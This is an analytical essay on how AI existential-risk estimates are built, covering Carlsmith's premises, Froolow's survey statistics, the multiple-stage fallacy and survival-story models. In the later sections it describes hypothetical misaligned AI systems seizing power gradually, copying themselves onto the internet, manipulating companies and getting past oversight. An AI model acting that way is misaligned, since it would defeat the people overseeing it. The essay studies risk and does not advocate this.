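| 70% | 10% | 7% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% |

The chance that both steps happen is the mean of the last column, 16 percent, rather than the median or geometric mean, which are both 7 percent. In a set of 400 imagined worlds, with 100 for each row, both steps happen in 1, 7, 7 and 49 of them, which makes 64 out of 400, or 16 percent.

Someone who ignored their doubt and used the average of 40 percent for each step would also get 16 percent. The doubt leaves the total probability the same but spreads out the possible values, with three cases well below 16 percent and one far above it.

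Sampling also left the mean unchanged in Froolow's survey. The 18.7 percent in the table and the 1.6 percent from the sampled worlds average the answers at different stages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. The table takes the geometric mean of the odds for each question and then multiplies the results. Taking plain averages for each question and multiplying those gives 9.7 percent, the same as the plain average of the 5,000 sampled worlds. The drop to 1.6 percent came from summarising those worlds with a geometric mean.

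A 2023 model by the MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risk) project separates the two effects more clearly. It is an interactive version of Carlsmith's six premises, built in the modelling program Analytica. Users can enter their own probabilities or start from Carlsmith's or his reviewers', then choose how much uncertainty to add.

The model represents that uncertainty with a logit-normal distribution for each premise. It converts each reviewer's probability into the logarithm of its odds, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 2.2 and 99 percent becomes 4.6. It then fits a bell curve to the converted numbers and turns the curve back into probabilities. Without the conversion, a bell curve around 95 percent would include impossible values above 100 percent.

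When the model starts from Carlsmith's April 2021 credences and widens the curves for all six steps, the median total falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean falls only slightly. The mean falls because the model keeps each step's median fixed, and a curve centred on 95 percent has much more room to spread down than up. If the model kept each step's mean fixed instead, the mean total would not change.

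Whether more uncertainty raises or lowers the median risk also depends on the argument's wording. If the steps described what must go right for humanity to survive, more uncertainty would raise the median.

### Why the method works for aliens

Froolow borrowed the sampling method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations when many estimates suggest there should be lots of them. Those estimates also multiply several uncertain numbers. Sandberg and his colleagues showed that accounting for the uncertainty makes an empty galaxy unsurprising, and their reasoning is sound.

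In Carlsmith's model, uncertainty about each step leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged if the steps are independent and their averages stay fixed. The uncertain quantity is itself a probability, and the chance of catastrophe is the average of that probability over all the possibilities. Uncertainty does matter when people ask why they see no aliens, because they are asking how much of the distribution lies below one civilisation, and wider uncertainty puts more of it there. For example, if a coin flip decided whether there would be 10 billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would be a 50 percent chance of none.

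### The critics and Froolow's reply

Several readers objected to the geometric mean when the essay came out. One described a bet that pays 80 dollars for a win and costs 20 dollars for a loss, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 or 49 percent. The overall chance of winning is 25 percent, so the bet gains 5 dollars on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9 percent, and anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

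*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar case about combining expert opinions, recommending the plain average when it's unclear which expert to trust. If one expert gives an event a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent, the plain average is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 3.2 percent.

Defenders of the geometric mean point to large collections of past forecasts on which it did better than the plain average. They use it to combine several forecasters' all-things-considered opinions about one event. Froolow's sampled worlds could be read as such opinions, but then it doesn't follow that humanity probably lives in a low-risk world. If they are instead possible states of the world, as Froolow describes them, the plain average is the right way to combine them.

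Froolow replied that the preference for the geometric mean was weak, and that the main point was the spread of risks. For example, an estate agent might warn a buyer that houses in the area have a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. If a builder then explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50 percent chance and the others 1 percent, the average risk hasn't changed, but the buyer should now find out who did the wiring. Similarly, Froolow wanted funders to spend more on learning whether AI risk is high or low, and to prepare a different strategy for each.

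That advice makes sense if the high and low risks correspond to facts that people could discover, as with the wiring, but the survey can't show that they do. Another critic imagined two respondents. One thinks survival depends on an unpredictable coin flip in 2040, and the other thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. Both would answer 50 percent, though research could help only the second. The spread between Froolow's worlds measures how much 42 people disagree. Froolow accepted that the result describes the beliefs of people interested in AI risk and is only as good as those beliefs.

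A few extreme answers also strongly affect the 1.6 percent. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7 percent. Carlsmith's reviewers are another example. For the eight other than Thorstad who answered all six questions, the plain average of the implied totals is 12.6 percent and the geometric mean is 4.7 percent. Adding Thorstad lowers the plain average to 11.2 percent and the geometric mean to 1.2 percent.

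Open Philanthropy gave Froolow's essay, which it listed under the name Alex Bates, a third prize of 25,000 dollars in its 2023 contest. It noted that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries. Jason Schukraft, who organised the contest, said the winning entries as a group hadn't changed the judges' views much.

### Steps that rise and fall together

The example with four cases assumed that the two steps were independent. High-impact failures and Disempowerment may not be, since both depend on how well people respond to misbehaving AI systems. Suppose each step has a 10 percent chance if the response is good and a 70 percent chance if it is poor. The cases with one high and one low number disappear, so the chance that both steps happen is either 1 or 49 percent, and the average rises from 16 to 25 percent.

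The general rule for two uncertain probabilities X and Y is

average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + Cov(X, Y).

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high together. Here it adds 9 percentage points to the original 16 percent, for a total of 25 percent. If one step were always high when the other was low, the covariance would subtract 9 points, leaving 7 percent. The geometric mean of the products is 7 percent in all three situations, so it doesn't distinguish a 7 percent risk from a 25 percent risk.

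The chain rule gives the same answer. Take 100 worlds with a good response and 100 with a poor one. High-impact failures happen in 10 of the first group and 70 of the second, which is 80 of the 200 worlds, or 40 percent. Disempowerment follows in 1 of those 10 and 49 of those 70, which is 50 of the 80, or 62.5 percent. The probability for the Disempowerment step averages 40 percent across all 200 worlds, but it is 62.5 percent in the worlds with high-impact failures because most of those have poor responses. Multiplying the 40 percent chance of high-impact failures by 62.5 percent gives 25 percent.

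Someone who estimates conditional probabilities correctly has already made this adjustment. Carlsmith tried to make it when he chose his 40 percent for Disempowerment. The total is too low when estimators forget the adjustment, or when a method mixes different people's answers, as Froolow's did.

One critic illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of six steps a 10 percent chance, and Bjorn gives each 99 percent. Multiplying the steps gives a total of one in a million for Aida and 94 percent for Bjorn, an average of 47 percent. If each step's estimate is instead drawn at random from either forecaster, the average total is only 2.6 percent. But if the first step happens, that is evidence for Bjorn's view, so his estimate should count for more at the second.

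Froolow called correlation the strongest objection to the essay, but found only modest correlations in the survey, mostly involving Alignment difficulty. In reply to another reader, Froolow later multiplied each respondent's own six answers together instead of mixing answers from different respondents. The geometric mean rose from 1.6 to 2.3 percent, and the plain average from about 9.7 to 17.3 percent. Froolow thought an error of this size was tolerable when estimates differ by factors of ten or more. But it matters for judging how likely catastrophe is, because it moves the plain average from well below the Future Fund's 15 percent to slightly above it.

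Carlsmith's reviewers show the same pattern. The eight reviewers' own totals average 12.6 percent, but multiplying their average answers for the six premises gives only 7.8 percent. Most of the difference arises because reviewers who gave high probabilities to the upstream premises tended to give high ones to the bridging premises too. Their answers for High-impact failures and Disempowerment are barely correlated, since Anonymous 1 and Aschenbrenner are each optimistic about only one of the two.

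How much of this correlation to keep depends on its cause. If pessimists give high numbers at every step because of their temperament, mixing their answers with other people's removes a bias. If they have a consistent view, for instance that institutions respond badly to unfamiliar threats, mixing discards part of their argument. The survey answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

### The steps that separate safe worlds from dangerous ones

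Froolow also compared the answers behind "safe" worlds, with a risk below 3 percent, and "dangerous" ones, with a risk above 35 percent. The answers about incentives looked the same in both groups, so learning more about that step would do little to show which kind of world we live in. Alignment difficulty was more informative, because hardly any dangerous world had a probability of 20 percent or less for that step.

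The most informative steps were Disempowerment and the one about deliberate misuse. Because Froolow was mainly concerned about AI that escapes human control, he recommends research on whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over. He thought a safe world was very likely if the chance of containing it was about 60 percent or better. The contest version of the essay is inconsistent about the best early sign, which is the ease of alignment in its summary but containment in its analysis.

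Disempowerment also stands out in other parts of the survey. After Froolow removed the extreme answers, it was the only step on which the remaining answers differed by a factor of ten or more. Experts gave it 76 percent, compared with 57 percent for all respondents. Froolow attributes almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals to this step, but that overstates its share. On a log scale, Disempowerment accounts for about three fifths of the gap between the totals of 18.7 and 29.6 percent, and the step about deliberate misuse accounts for most of the rest.

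The survey is weaker evidence about High-impact failures because Froolow changed the question. Carlsmith's premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, while Froolow's requires only that an AGI will meet inputs that give it the power to cause a lot of damage. Respondents gave this a probability of 85 percent. Some of the doubt that Carlsmith's reviewers expressed about High-impact failures may therefore appear under Disempowerment in the survey.

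### When timing matters

In a follow-up essay, Froolow considered uncertainty about when events happen. Carlsmith's premises must all hold for a catastrophe to occur, and the order of events outside the argument doesn't matter. Froolow recast the premises as a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a permanent totalitarian government. Whichever comes first prevents the others.

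Each step's probability stayed fixed at its survey average, so any change would come from the new structure. The computer drew the dates at random from respondents' answers. Adding the race lowered the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent, though part of that risk shifted to the unrelated disasters.

Here uncertainty lowers the mean as well as the median. The median respondent expected catastrophe, if it came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that used only those dates, the solution would always come a few years too late. But about 20 percent of respondents expected the solution first, and drawing dates from the whole range includes those cases. As with the Fermi paradox, the result depends on how much of a distribution falls on one side of a threshold, here the date of the catastrophe.

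The reduction is much smaller if AGI arrives soon. In Froolow's model, moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, because researchers get more time.

The estimate also relies on optimistic assumptions. In the model, solving alignment immediately brings the risk from out-of-control AI to zero, as if every developer adopted the solution the day it was found. Froolow acknowledged that real progress would probably come in several steps. Respondents may also have allowed for a timely solution when judging how likely AI was to disempower humanity, in which case the model counts that possibility twice. And because the model draws dates at random, it can pair one person's date for catastrophe with another's date for alignment, which loses any connection between the two.

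## Does splitting the risk into steps bias the total?

The chain rule is exact for any number of steps, but the total is only as accurate as the probabilities people put into it. Some critics think people judge probabilities worse when an argument has many steps, and that their errors mostly make the total too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this objection in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares later led. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all raised versions of the objection in their reviews of Carlsmith's report.

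### Silver's forecast and three errors

Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early free-for-all through the first state votes to the final contest for delegates. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, and those chances multiply to a little under 2 percent. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put that chance at 74 percent.

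Yudkowsky describes three errors that tend to occur in arguments like this:

- People update too little on the earlier steps. Silver should have asked how a Trump who had already won four times would do in the last two stages. Yudkowsky suspects he pictured the Trump of August 2015 instead.
- People avoid high probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Yet the markets' 74 percent required something like 90 percent for one of the last two stages and 80 percent for the other.
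- People overlook other routes to the same outcome, and so multiply by steps that don't have to happen. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

The mistake about the last two stages was large but doesn't account for most of Silver's surprise. If he had given those stages a combined 74 percent and kept 50 percent for each of the first four, his total would have been 4.6 percent, about three times his estimate but still small. According to *multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, his low starting estimate may have been reasonable. A single forecast can't show how often people make these errors.

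The first error is hard to avoid because a surprising success usually has a cause, and the cause often affects what happens next. Yudkowsky's harshest example is the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about 30 steps, of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) will work. A commenter who partly agreed with Yudkowsky noted that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make somebody more likely to invent a way to revive people. Someone who judged the later steps while picturing today's small industry would make their probabilities too low.

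In a reply to Soares, Carlsmith suggested three causes that could link the steps in his own argument: a fast increase in AI capabilities, the incompetence of governments and companies, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with when APS systems arrive or how well people respond. If those are separate facts, learning one shouldn't change the probability of the others much.

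### How much reluctance could matter

Small errors in each step compound when the steps are multiplied. If someone understates each of six steps by a tenth, for example by writing 81 percent instead of 90, the total comes out 47 percent too low. With three steps, the same error would make it 27 percent too low. If Carlsmith understated each of his first five premises by a tenth, and the sixth, Catastrophe, is really certain, his total should have been 9.2 percent instead of 5.1.

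Soares makes a stronger claim in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks that people trying to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50 percent at every step, so an argument with *n* steps drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever its subject. That is 12.5 percent for three steps and about 1.6 percent for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent falls between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

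A drift towards the middle can also raise the total, because it lowers the probabilities of likely steps but raises those of unlikely ones. Someone who believes a step has a 5 percent chance, but writes 10 because it feels safer, doubles the total. Most of the reviewers who gave Carlsmith's argument a very low total put at least one step far below 50 percent, and the superforecasters' final median for Disempowerment was 5 percent. Reluctance to use extreme numbers would make such estimates too high.

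Reluctance also can't explain why the superforecasters' bridging product is 49 times lower than Carlsmith's, since they would need to have understated the probability of each of the three bridging premises by a factor of 3.7 on average. Failing to update on the earlier steps can cause errors that large, as it did for the forecaster whose six answers multiplied to 1/700 of their own estimate of the total.

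### Soares's two sets of numbers

Soares answered a shorter version of the argument, in which Carlsmith had cut the six premises to three. He then made quick guesses at all six, rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

| What has to happen by 2070 | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 85% | 85% |
| Alignment is hard, and unsafe systems look tempting | 95% | 90% (Incentives 100% × Alignment difficulty 90%) |
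| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% (High-impact failures 95% × Disempowerment 95% × Catastrophe 100%) |
| Total | 77% | 69% |

Soares would have needed to average 98.3 percent for each part to keep the last step at 95 percent after splitting it into three. He had predicted that his six-step total would come out lower, and he took the result as a sign that he, too, falls for the fallacy. He thinks both totals are too low.

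But splitting the argument lowered Soares's total by only about a tenth, and his three-step total is 15 times Carlsmith's. Nearly all of that gap comes from their different opinions about AI and institutions, as Soares expected. Soares thinks alignment could go unsolved without being extraordinarily hard, if solving it takes longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that a new program will have no bugs. Carlsmith expects researchers to have years of work with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem.

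On the last step, Soares points to Covid-19, which he calls a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics. He predicted that governments would not respond by ending gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. If governments can't stop a few academics, he sees little hope that they will restrain an enormously profitable industry. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the retreat from nuclear power after much smaller accidents. He expected that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before governments stopped it by turning off the internet, research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters would follow. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but predicted that it wouldn't happen.

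Carlsmith's main guess was that his estimate is lower than Soares's because he gives more weight to optimistic possibilities on many separate questions. He therefore has real doubts about several premises that Soares puts above 90 percent, and together these doubts lower his total. Combining them this way is correct if the questions are separate. If one underlying fact settles several of them, he has counted the same doubt more than once.

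### Carlsmith's shorter and reversed versions

Carlsmith anticipated the objection in his report. He warned that readers might fail to imagine the earlier premises being true, and that adding premises might lower the total because people hesitate to give high probabilities. In an appendix, he therefore restated the argument in three steps instead of six, and then restated both versions in reverse, so that the steps described how humanity might avoid the catastrophe. All four versions gave about a 5 percent risk.

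The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions. If he settled on 5 percent first and then chose numbers to fit, the shorter version would carry over any bias in the longer one. He acknowledged that the biases could remain. A better test would give the two versions to separate groups who had seen neither Carlsmith's numbers nor the other version.

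Soares also objects that reversing the argument doesn't remove the pull towards a low risk. Catastrophe requires every premise to hold, so one failed premise is enough for survival. A cautious person who gives each of six premises a 50 percent chance will get a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe and a 63 in 64 chance of survival, whichever way the argument is stated. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the reversed versions mainly for a different problem, which is that people think it virtuous to be sceptical of any claim put in front of them.

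### Asking what must go right

Soares's preferred check is an argument for survival in which every step is necessary. He supposed that humanity needs three things to get through to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, for a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Soares stressed that these weren't his own numbers. He used them to show that whichever outcome needs all the steps will look unlikely.

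Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but denied that all three things are needed. There is some chance of surviving a short timeline, for example, or of a mediocre research community solving an easy problem. If humanity is sure to survive when it gets all three things and survives half the time otherwise, its overall chance of survival is 22.5 percent plus half of the remaining 77.5 percent, or about 61 percent. To reach Carlsmith's 95 percent, humanity would have to survive in about 94 percent of the worlds where at least one of the three is missing. This calculation doesn't decide who is right, but it shows how confident someone needs to be in humanity's ability to cope with bad conditions to accept a 5 percent risk.

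Lifland reached a similar objection by thinking about board games, in which good players look for win conditions, positions from which they are fairly sure to win. For AI, the final win condition would be a world in which aligned APS systems keep the chance of anyone building a dangerous one close to zero. An intermediate win condition might be an agreement among the leading developers to slow down while safe, limited AI systems help police the rest. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular set of systems will disempower humanity, when they should ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such systems.

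A small risk adds up if it recurs. Suppose that, once people can build APS systems, there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody deploys one that takes over. Over 30 years without a lasting solution, the risk is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent, but a reader who pictures one dangerous moment might answer 2 percent. Lifland therefore thinks very high probabilities may be right for some premises, even though they feel overconfident.

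Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of reaching a good future would involve too many other factors, including human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that reaching a state in which nobody deploys disempowering systems is important, and that his report could have emphasised it more. Lifland's objection mostly concerns the High-impact failures and Disempowerment steps, to which he gave 90 and 80 percent. Putting those two numbers into Carlsmith's model raises its total from 5 to 14 percent.

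### Estimators who distrust their own product

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 percent, but his stated total is 65 percent. In a comment on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's collection of the reviews, he said his real view was more pessimistic than the product because of the multiple-stage fallacy. He gave Timelines 77 percent. If the catastrophe requires APS systems, his stated total implies an 84 percent chance of catastrophe given that they exist, while his answers to the other five premises imply 57 percent. So either some of those five answers are lower than he really believes, or he expects much of the risk to come by routes that the premises leave out.

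Another reason he gave was that people should defer at least a little to the pessimists. Carlsmith offered Soares a similar argument with two steps, that AGI arrives by 2070 and that the researchers who expect disaster once it does are right. For illustration, someone might put the chance of AGI at 80 percent and give 20 percent weight to researchers who put the risk at 90 percent. That alone would make the risk about 14 percent. This argument is short, but its second step is no easier to judge than Carlsmith's premises, and it leaves out the reasons for thinking the pessimists right or wrong.

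Some people with low estimates also distrust the product. Garfinkel would have guessed a couple of percent, but multiplying his six answers gave 0.4 percent. He was sympathetic to the idea that the number of steps had pulled his answer down, even if the argument needs them all, and Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic too. To reach 2 percent, Garfinkel would have had to raise his six answers by an average of about 30 percent of their value.

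In the last section of its survey, Good Judgment warned the superforecasters that they might not condition fully on the earlier premises, or might avoid extreme probabilities even when these were warranted. It then asked whether the product of their answers was significantly higher or lower than the probability they would have given the conclusion directly.

In September 2022, the group's stated total was lower than the product of its median step estimates, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's objection predicts. In the final figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the stated total was higher than the product, which fits the objection better. Individual answers are a better guide than medians, and most forecasters gave a total close to the product of their own step estimates. But some of them may have multiplied their estimates to get the total.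 Understating every step by a tenth would also be hard to notice, because it would lower the total by slightly less than a factor of two.

### Steps that really are needed

Carlsmith's main reply to the fallacy is that some claims do require many things to happen. An example is the prediction that, next New Year's Day, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Merging the three events into one would make the prediction look simpler without making it more likely. He thinks that judging the conclusion directly, or using very few premises, can hide how much has to go wrong. He also thinks any argument for AI catastrophe has at least two parts, that somebody builds the AI and that it then defeats humanity, and he regards three as close to the minimum.

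When the probabilities of several steps rise and fall together, he also suggests making their common cause a separate step. If Trump's chances at every stage depended on whether he was an unusually effective campaigner, a forecaster could first estimate the probability that he was, then estimate his chances at each stage if he was and if he wasn't. Nanda wanted something similar in Carlsmith's argument, with warning shots as a separate variable. Anonymous 1 wanted a simpler, less detailed structure.

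Several readers of Yudkowsky objected to the word "fallacy" because it let critics dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. They saw no obvious errors in Kaufman's cryonics estimate, and Kaufman had already published a revised version without the steps he considered very likely to succeed. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) treated Yudkowsky's three errors as a way to get a predictive model wrong. One reader passed on a comment from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters split questions into stages all the time. Those forecasters had accurate records, so the method can work, although most of their questions resolved within months and gave them constant practice at updating.

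### Where the steps are cut

Even a careful estimator can only give probabilities for the steps on the list, and two of Carlsmith's divisions have drawn complaints. The alignment difficulty step asks both whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether the unsafe ones look attractive to deploy. Soares suspects that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about the second question, because he expects people to deploy systems that look bad. A team might, for example, see its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans no longer appear, or release an unsafe system because a foreign government has already stolen a copy and is using it recklessly. Carlsmith found the second example easy to imagine but expected a much bigger alarm in the first.

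Suppose Carlsmith had moved the question of attractiveness out of Alignment difficulty and had put the chance that safe systems are much harder to build at 70 percent. To keep his total at 5.1 percent, he would then have had to lower High-impact failures from 65 to 37 percent, which would have cut his bridging product from 25 to 14 percent. How much the bridging premises lower his estimate therefore depends partly on how he words the argument.

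The wording can also leave out some of the risk. In 1,000 futures where the first two premises hold, alignment is hard in 700 under these numbers. Unsafe systems look attractive in 400 of those 700, and 260 of the 400 suffer a trillion dollars of damage. The other 300 futures where alignment is hard count as safe. If Soares is right about desperate decisions, and 100 of those 300 also end in that much damage, High-impact failures rises to 51 percent in the reworded version and the total rises to 7.1 percent.

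The trillion-dollar threshold fits neither a sudden takeover nor a gradual one very well. In 100 futures where the first three premises hold, Carlsmith's credences imply that 65 have damage above the threshold. People lose power permanently in 26 of those and recover in 39. Soares thinks there will be very few recoveries, because a system that can do so much damage can usually take over. If all 39 recoveries become takeovers, Disempowerment rises to 100 percent and Carlsmith's total to 12.8 percent. If they all become futures without serious damage, High-impact failures falls to 26 percent, Disempowerment still rises to 100 percent, and the total doesn't change. The effect of rejecting the threshold on the total therefore depends on which way those futures go. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been thinking of revising his number for Disempowerment, since a trillion dollars of damage and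 a complete loss of power may occur together more often than he had assumed.

AI systems could take over gradually without ever causing a trillion dollars of damage, the threshold for High-impact failures. Carlsmith, replying to Aschenbrenner, described AI systems that copy themselves onto the internet and quietly make money, or persuade a company to do what they want. People might never correct these smaller seizures of power, and would put up with them as they do with other problems. If humanity eventually lost control this way in 5 of the 35 futures that never reach the threshold, Carlsmith's total would be 6.1 percent. To include such cases, High-impact failures would have to measure how much power AI systems have taken instead of how much damage they have done.

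Gradual change also makes the Disempowerment premise less clear. Garfinkel found it hard to give that premise a probability because he wasn't sure which outcomes counted. His example was the world of economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith said such a world would be an edge case under his definitions if people reached it one trade at a time without wanting the result. Counting it would raise the Disempowerment estimate. It would probably also lower the Catastrophe estimate, because people would have partly chosen some of the added futures.

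## Do other decompositions put the weight on the same steps?

Carlsmith's wording partly determines how much his bridging premises matter, so this section compares his estimate with others that divide the path to catastrophe differently. Three philosophers list the ways in which humanity could survive. Paul Christiano gives separate probabilities for several bad endings. Michael Cohen adds up the routes by which people might avoid one kind of dangerous system. Cohen and the philosophers see less chance of recovery than Carlsmith does after people deploy misaligned systems, mainly because they have more powerful systems in mind.

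### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the philosophers describe two main ways for each one to fail:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
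- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some of these systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story is a layer of defence, and catastrophe requires all four to fail. The chance of catastrophe is therefore the product of each layer's chance of failing, assuming the earlier layers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary estimators. The figures below are each estimator's chances that a layer succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

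| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

None of these rows is the philosophers' own estimate. They claim only that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that the strong optimist is too confident. In support, they point out that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75 percent chance to keep the risk under 5 percent.

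The table's arithmetic is right, but the discussion around it contains two slips. For someone who gives each layer a 5 to 25 percent chance of holding, the philosophers report a risk of roughly 24 to 81 percent. The lower figure should be 32 percent, which is 0.75 to the fourth power. They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that number is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99 percent, about three times the pessimist's 34 percent.

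### How much rests on oversight

Only Oversight comes after misalignment in this list. Its weight can be compared with that of Carlsmith's bridging premises by counting how many times each step halves the chance of catastrophe. The moderate optimist's four layers each halve it once, from 100 to 6.25 percent overall, so Oversight accounts for a quarter of the reduction. More generally, a step that fails to prevent catastrophe with probability *p* counts as log₂(1/*p*) halvings. Oversight accounts for 33 percent of the reduction in the alignment fan's estimate and 14 percent in the cultural plateau fan's. The bridging premises account for 47 percent in Carlsmith's (April 2021) and 86 percent in the superforecasters' (May 2023).

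Some of that difference comes from how the two lists classify the same event. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the most plausible routes to a worldwide ban. If misaligned systems did several trillion dollars of damage and governments then permanently banned further development, Disempowerment would be the step that did not happen in Carlsmith's list. In Cappelen and colleagues' list, the event would count as a cultural plateau, because the ban came before anyone built a system powerful enough to destroy humanity. If every ban were a response to misaligned systems, the share of the reduction that comes after misalignment would rise to 50 percent for the moderate optimist, 48 percent for the alignment fan and 63 percent for the cultural plateau fan.

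Carlsmith's bridging product corresponds to a 75 percent chance of survival, and the superforecasters' corresponds to 99.5 percent, or 98.8 percent without the Catastrophe step. Both of the superforecasters' figures are higher than the 90 percent that the strong optimist gives Oversight, and Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the superforecasters, because Carlsmith's premises end in 2070, while the philosophers consider a few thousand years. A 0.1 percent risk each year adds up to about 5 percent over 50 years and 95 percent over 3,000. So someone could consistently be very confident in oversight until 2070 and very doubtful about it in the long run.

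Cappelen and colleagues think the risk would keep recurring. More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and they expect limits on how reliable people can make those safeguards. Better AI could also improve safety, but they expect capabilities to outpace safeguards from time to time, and one such period may be enough for a catastrophe. They also doubt that developers would ever stop at a safe level of capability, since giving up a little control might bring much more power. They note that developers are already moving beyond systems that carry almost no risk of serious harm. But a few years of commercial competition are weak evidence about how people would act over millennia, especially after a disaster. If aligned systems eventually made a takeover impossible, the yearly risk would fall to zero and the total risk would stop growing.

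The layers can also interfere with each other. In one of the philosophers' scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. So good oversight of weak systems can lower the chance of a cultural plateau.

For this reason, they suggest that some safety work should go into "accident leveraging", which means preparing to turn an accident into a ban. They don't support causing accidents, and they accept that preventing one avoids the harm it would have done. But they think people who hope for a ban may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident to licensing products beforehand, since licensing would prevent more accidents. Whether this helps depends on whether governments would respond to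 an accident with a lasting ban, which Carlsmith also disagrees about with Soares and Kokotajlo.

### Survival stories missing from the list

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that an estimate based on a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, because humanity might survive in a way nobody listed, and that one based on a list of premises gives a lower bound, because catastrophe might come by an unlisted route. He recommends using both.

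Dung thinks Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne neglected the story of "multipolar" survival, in which there are many superhuman AI systems and the aligned ones keep the misaligned ones in check. Oversight doesn't quite cover this, because AI systems, not people, stop the misaligned ones. In their published reply, they accept that their method gives an upper bound and say they would be happy to add the multipolar case as a fifth story.

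If the moderate optimist also gives the fifth story a 50 percent chance, the risk falls from 6.25 to 3.1 percent, below the philosophers' 5 percent. A 20 percent chance brings it down to exactly 5 percent. The philosophers doubt that their method overstates the risk by much. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The friend might have some other reason, but probably won't. However, people have seen many friends miss parties and have never seen anyone survive superhuman AI, so there is less reason to trust that the list of survival stories is nearly complete.

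The reply also gives a simple argument that many competing systems might be safer than one. If each superhuman system has a 30 percent chance of being aligned, a single system gives humanity a 30 percent chance of survival. If there are thousands and they bargain, the aligned ones end up with about 30 percent of the world's resources, and humanity survives with a share. The philosophers then list reasons to doubt this argument. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, the misaligned ones might be able to kill people easily anyway, and aligned systems might be weaker because making them safe reduces their performance.

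Another critic, Rory Svarc, points out that conflict need not lead to destruction, since countries with conflicting goals usually don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other because they can do each other serious harm, whereas humans might be unable to harm a superhuman AI. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith had the same disagreement over Disempowerment. Dividing the argument differently changes which step raises the question of whether anything could still check a misaligned system, but doesn't answer it.

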